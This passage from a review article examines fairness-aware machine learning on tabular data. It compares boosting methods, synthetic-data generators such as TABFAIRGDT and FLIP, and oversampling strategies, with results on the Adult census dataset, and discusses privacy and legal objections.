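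On Adult, FABBOO left a statistical parity gap of 0.2 points, compared with 17.8 for ordinary online boosting, which has no fairness correction. The massaging method from 2019 left an even larger gap of 23.7 points. Iosifidis and colleagues say this happened because the method corrects each chunk separately, which lets small gaps accumulate. The classifier may also have mattered, since this test used decision trees instead of the nearest-neighbour classifier that had done best in 2019. The result is strong evidence against that form of data correction, but it came two years after AdaFair, so it cannot explain why the authors developed AdaFair.

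AdaFair handles one protected attribute at a time. Roy, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Multi-fairness under class-imbalance*, extended it to several, such as sex and race. Their algorithm, MFBPP, calculates an extra weight for each attribute and gives a misclassified record the largest of them. On the Adult dataset, MFBPP correctly classified 79% of high-income people in the worst-served protected group, compared with 63% for AdaFair, but its overall accuracy was lower (81% compared with 84%). MFBPP compares groups one attribute at a time, so it does not directly measure how the classifier treats combinations such as Black women.

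*MMM-fair* (Swati, Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2025) describes MMM-Fair, a free software toolkit that builds on this algorithm. Users must specify the protected attributes and choose a definition of fairness. The program then trains a range of models and plots their accuracy against their unfairness, so that users can decide which compromise to accept. It works only with data in tables.

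## What has later work shown about synthetic data and fairness?

Ntoutsi returned to data augmentation in 2024, after working for several years mostly on changing the learning algorithm. In *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*, Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) compared five ways of generating records and four rules for deciding how many to add to each subgroup. Most earlier methods for data with both class and group imbalance relied on SMOTE, and few researchers had tested newer generators on this problem.

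### Four ways to balance the data

On the Adult census data, the four rules, or sampling strategies, work as follows:

- **Protected** adds women of any income until there are as many women as men, as SMOTE(Gender) did in 2018.
- **Class** adds high-income people within each sex until they equal the low-income people. The 2018 paper did this for women only.
- **Class & protected** makes all four subgroups as large as the largest one, low-income men.
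- **Class (ratio)** adds high-income women until high incomes are as common among women as among men. The 2018 paper had no equivalent.

Ratio matching needs far fewer synthetic records than the other options. The 2018 training set had 6,377 high-income and 13,971 low-income men, and 1,091 high-income and 8,677 low-income women. To match the men's ratio, it would need 8,677 × 6,377 / 13,971 ≈ 3,961 high-income women. Adding 2,870 would therefore raise the high-income share of women to the men's 31%. The 2018 option added 7,585 to raise that share to half.

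The five generators range from simple to complex. SMOTE-NC adapts SMOTE to data with both numerical and categorical attributes. SDV-GC fits a statistical distribution to each attribute and estimates how the attributes vary together. CTGAN trains one neural network to produce records and another to distinguish them from real ones. TVAE trains a neural network to compress each record into a short code and rebuild the record from it, then generates new records from new codes. CART generates one attribute at a time with decision trees.

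Panagiotou and colleagues trained XGBoost, a boosting method, on each augmented dataset without sex as an input, then tested it on real records. The table gives the resulting equalized odds differences for the Adult dataset. The record counts come from applying the strategies to the 2018 training set.

| Strategy | Synthetic records needed | Difference with SMOTE-NC | Range across the five generators |
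|---|---|---|---|
| None (real data) | 0 | 0.122 | – |
| Protected | 10,580 | 0.160 | 0.116–0.160 |
| Class | 15,180 | 0.133 | 0.116–0.155 |
| Class & protected | 25,768 | 0.127 | 0.122–0.169 |
| Class (ratio) | 2,870 | 0.095 | 0.079–0.137 |

With SMOTE-NC, adding women regardless of income made the classifier less fair, as the 2018 results would suggest. The gap between the shares of high-income men and high-income women it correctly identified grew from 5.9 to 10.5 percentage points. Ratio matching reduced the equalized odds difference with four of the five generators, and TVAE produced the largest reduction. Panagiotou and colleagues attribute ratio matching's success to the small number of synthetic records it adds, which limits how many unrealistic ones it can introduce.

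The improvement had a cost that the paper's labels obscure. It reports a ROC AUC of 0.798 for real data, whereas a later paper by the same group reports 0.926 on Adult with a similar classifier. The lower figure is almost certainly balanced accuracy, which is what an AUC calculation gives if it uses yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. In that case, the share of high-income people found (t) and the share of low-income people classified correctly (s) follow from two equations:

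(t + s) / 2 = 0.798 and 0.248t + 0.752s = 0.868

The second equation is ordinary accuracy, with 24.8% of people high-income. Solving the equations gives t = 66% and s = 94%. After ratio matching with SMOTE-NC, balanced accuracy was 0.768 and accuracy 0.854, so t fell to 60% while s stayed at 94%. The classifier became fairer but found fewer high-income people overall. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi had criticised other fairness methods for this weakness when they introduced AdaFair.

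Ratio matching also did little to improve equalized odds on two of the other datasets. On a Dutch census, where the task is to predict occupation level, the equalized odds difference was 0.092 with real data and between 0.090 and 0.099 with ratio matching. On credit card clients, where the task is to predict missed payments, it was 0.034 with real data and between 0.032 and 0.039 with ratio matching. On German Credit, balancing only the numbers of men and women widened the difference with every generator. The figures are averages over six runs, and the paper does not report how much the runs varied.

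Panagiotou and colleagues name CART as the best generator overall. It usually had the highest balanced accuracy, and it took 1.3 seconds to learn from Adult and produce 10,000 records, compared with 19 seconds for SMOTE-NC and 216 for CTGAN. Its fairness results were mixed. With ratio matching on Adult, it gave the smallest statistical parity gap, 11.7 points instead of 17.8, but its equalized odds difference of 0.137 was worse than with real data.

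### TABFAIRGDT: replacing the training data

The same group then built a fair generator from decision trees. TABFAIRGDT, which Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues (2025), in *TABFAIRGDT*, describe, replaces the whole training set instead of adding to it. It works in four steps:

1. Draw the first attribute, such as age, at random from the real values.
2. Train a decision tree on the real data to predict the next attribute from the earlier ones. Send each synthetic person down the tree to a leaf, the end of a branch, and draw a value from the real values in that leaf.
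3. Repeat this for the remaining attributes, and then for sex.
4. Train a last tree to predict income, change the probabilities in some of its leaves, and draw each person's income from them.

Only the last step makes the data fairer. Suppose one leaf predicts high income and mostly men reach it. Reversing its prediction would narrow the statistical parity gap but lower accuracy. The algorithm estimates both effects for every leaf and picks the leaves that narrow the gap most for the accuracy lost, until the estimated gap disappears. In each chosen leaf, p is the original probability of a high income, and λ sets the strength of the correction:

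new probability = p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)λ

If p is 80%, a λ of 0.3 lowers it to 62%. A λ of 1 should lower it to 20%, but the paper's example gives 0%. The discrepancy matters to anyone who programs the method from the paper, because the paper's main results use λ = 1. The new probability applies to everyone in the leaf, so the method treats a man and a woman with the same attributes alike.

Panagiotou and colleagues tested the method on six datasets against five rivals. TabularARGN is a commercial neural-network generator. CuTS and TabFairGAN are neural networks that first learn to imitate the data and then adjust for fairness. PreFair also protects privacy. FSMOTE uses SMOTE to make all four subgroups equal in size, so it is a form of class & protected. On Adult, a classifier trained on each dataset gave these results on real test records:

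| Training data | ROC AUC | Statistical parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.926 | 17.8 |
| TABFAIRGDT | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| TabularARGN | 0.901 | 7.1 |
| CuTS | 0.905 | 14.5 |
| TabFairGAN | 0.830 | 4.3 |
| PreFair | 0.760 | 5.7 |
| FSMOTE | 0.919 | 22.5 |

Averaged over the six datasets, TABFAIRGDT reduced the gap by 48% and ROC AUC by 1.85%. This is a modest improvement over the best competing method, TabularARGN. The results for each dataset imply that TabularARGN reduced the gap by about 42%, with nearly the same drop in AUC.

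FSMOTE, the method most similar to the 2018 one, widened the statistical parity gap on Adult, Bank and KDD Census. Its published average reduction of 25% excludes those three datasets as failures. With them included, the gap grew by about 3% on average. But statistical parity is a demanding measure for a method that balances the classes, because a classifier trained on balanced classes labels more people of both sexes high-income. This can widen the parity gap even if the classifier's error rates become more equal. Panagiotou and colleagues don't report error rates by sex or test ratio matching, the most promising strategy of 2024.

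TABFAIRGDT has a clearer advantage in realism. A classifier trained to tell its records from real ones had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.60 for TabularARGN and 0.64 for FSMOTE. The four other generators that replace the data produced impossible records, such as men listed as wives. TABFAIRGDT avoided this on the Adult dataset because it generates each person's sex after their family role. Such errors would be more serious in medical data, where a man might be recorded as pregnant.

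The method took about one second for 10,000 records with 10 attributes, but 18 minutes for 50,000 records with 500 attributes. A clinical study, *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence*, found a different generator based on decision trees computationally infeasible on one large hospital dataset.

### FLIP: fairness when the use is unknown

TABFAIRGDT corrects one outcome that the user names in advance. If a bank publishes synthetic data corrected for loan decisions and someone uses it to predict income instead, the correction may not carry over. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy for Fair and Private Data* (Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with FLIP, which is designed to remove every connection between sex and the other attributes. Ntoutsi co-authored this paper too.

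FLIP trains a neural network in two phases, using batches with equal numbers of men and women. In the first phase, the network learns to turn records into a numerical code and back. In the second, it changes the code so that men and women produce similar patterns of activity inside the network, while a penalty keeps the code close to what it was:

loss = distance from the first-phase code + λ × difference between men and women

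A second model then learns to generate new codes, which the first network turns into records. FLIP also adds random noise during training to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result.

Hyrup and colleagues measured fairness by the error rate of a classifier that predicted a person's sex from the other attributes, counting a higher error rate as fairer. Averaged over four datasets, with privacy protection on, the error rate was 68% higher for FLIP's data than for real data, compared with 26% higher for PreFair and 13% for TabularARGN. But a classifier trained on FLIP's data to predict the usual outcome had a 10% lower AUC, compared with 6% lower for TabularARGN. FLIP can also produce records of men listed as wives, because it is designed to weaken the link between sex and family role.

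None of these three papers compares a generator with AdaFair or FAE, so they do not test Ntoutsi's view, repeated in 2025, that correction during training is often more effective.

### Evidence from other groups

Independent work supports choosing new records by both group and class, but also shows that this can easily overcorrect. Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid, in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, compared nine versions of SMOTE on ten datasets, with five kinds of classifier and 50 random seeds. The researchers varied how many records to add to each subgroup and which real records to start from. Across the datasets, adding only records of disadvantaged people with the favourable outcome, especially those near the decision boundary, improved fairness without a large loss of accuracy.

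Their detailed results for race on Adult show the risk. Before correction, the classifier correctly identified high-income people 13 percentage points less often in the disadvantaged group. Resizing all four subgroups to remove the link between race and income, with randomly chosen starting records, gave that group a 2-point lead and left accuracy at 82%. Using the same subgroup sizes but starting records near the decision boundary gave it a 19-point lead, a larger gap than the original.

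*FARF* (2021), which describes a random forest for data streams, includes a test of augmentation. On the Adult dataset, a version that oversampled high-income women had a worse discrimination score than an ordinary random forest, at 19.36% against 16.32%. On a second census dataset, its score was slightly better, at 1.10% against 1.34%.

Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, tested eight common engineering practices, including ordinary oversampling, on five datasets. Together, the practices produced no statistically significant improvement in fairness on Adult, but they improved all three fairness measures on German Credit. They recommend oversampling on four of the datasets, including Adult, because the loss of performance was small relative to the change in fairness. However, the ratio they use, performance lost divided by fairness gained,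 is weak evidence because it is also positive when performance improves and fairness gets worse.

Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction*, studied classifiers that estimate whether someone will reoffend. They combined reweighting and other corrections before, during and after training on Compas and on RisCanvi, a dataset from Spain. Combinations generally dealt with bias better than single methods, which fits the FAE results, but some made disparities worse. This evidence is only indirect because the study did not test oversampling.

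### Objections to synthetic data

Generated records, like copied ones, can reproduce biased labels. Ratio matching changes how many women have the favourable label, but not the standard used to assign it. TABFAIRGDT changes labels to close the parity gap, without evidence about which original labels were biased. In census data, where the label is a reported income, the changed labels make the synthetic data less accurate.

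Hyrup and colleagues reply that comparison with the original data is the wrong test if those data are biased, since a fair dataset should differ from them. That is reasonable, but it leaves no way to check the result, because nobody knows what unbiased data would look like. A lower AUC could mean that the generator removed bias, destroyed useful information, or both.

A generator has few examples to learn from when a subgroup is rare, and the Adult dataset has fewer than 200 high-income women who are not white. Panagiotou and colleagues still improved fairness somewhat when they balanced the data by sex and race together. Ratio matching with CART reduced the equalized odds difference from 0.205 to 0.162, whereas equalizing subgroup sizes with SMOTE-NC raised it to 0.253. These figures are fragile because each test set contained fewer than 70 of these women, so changing the prediction for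 one woman shifts the group's result by at least 1.4 percentage points.

Privacy protection makes small groups even harder to handle. FLIP balances its batches, so it uses each record from a smaller group more often. This reveals more about the person the record describes unless the algorithm adds more noise.

The alternative is to collect more real records, which few researchers have studied. Deck, Zipperling and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 79 papers, of which 41 were original studies of changing data to improve fairness. Researchers reworked existing data in 35 of these studies and considered acquiring new data in only six. No study did both. Deck and colleagues counted synthetic records as reworked data because such records contain no newly collected information. They did not compare how well the methods work, so these counts show only which approach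 researchers prefer.

In their 2020 survey, Ntoutsi and colleagues asked whether it is legal to alter data to reduce bias. They found no general rule on how people may select or modify training data, but any processing of personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest. Synthetic data does not avoid this requirement, because the generator has to learn from real people's records, which usually include their sex or ethnicity.

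Differential privacy limits what the synthetic records reveal about any one person, but it does not provide a legal basis for using the original records. Hyrup and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to a second privacy measure, the number of real people whose closest match is a synthetic record.

Deck and colleagues argue that improving data may meet less resistance than adjusting a model's outputs, which can conflict with non-discrimination law. Their argument is strongest for collecting better data and weaker for TABFAIRGDT, which changes outcomes in the training data to equalise the groups.
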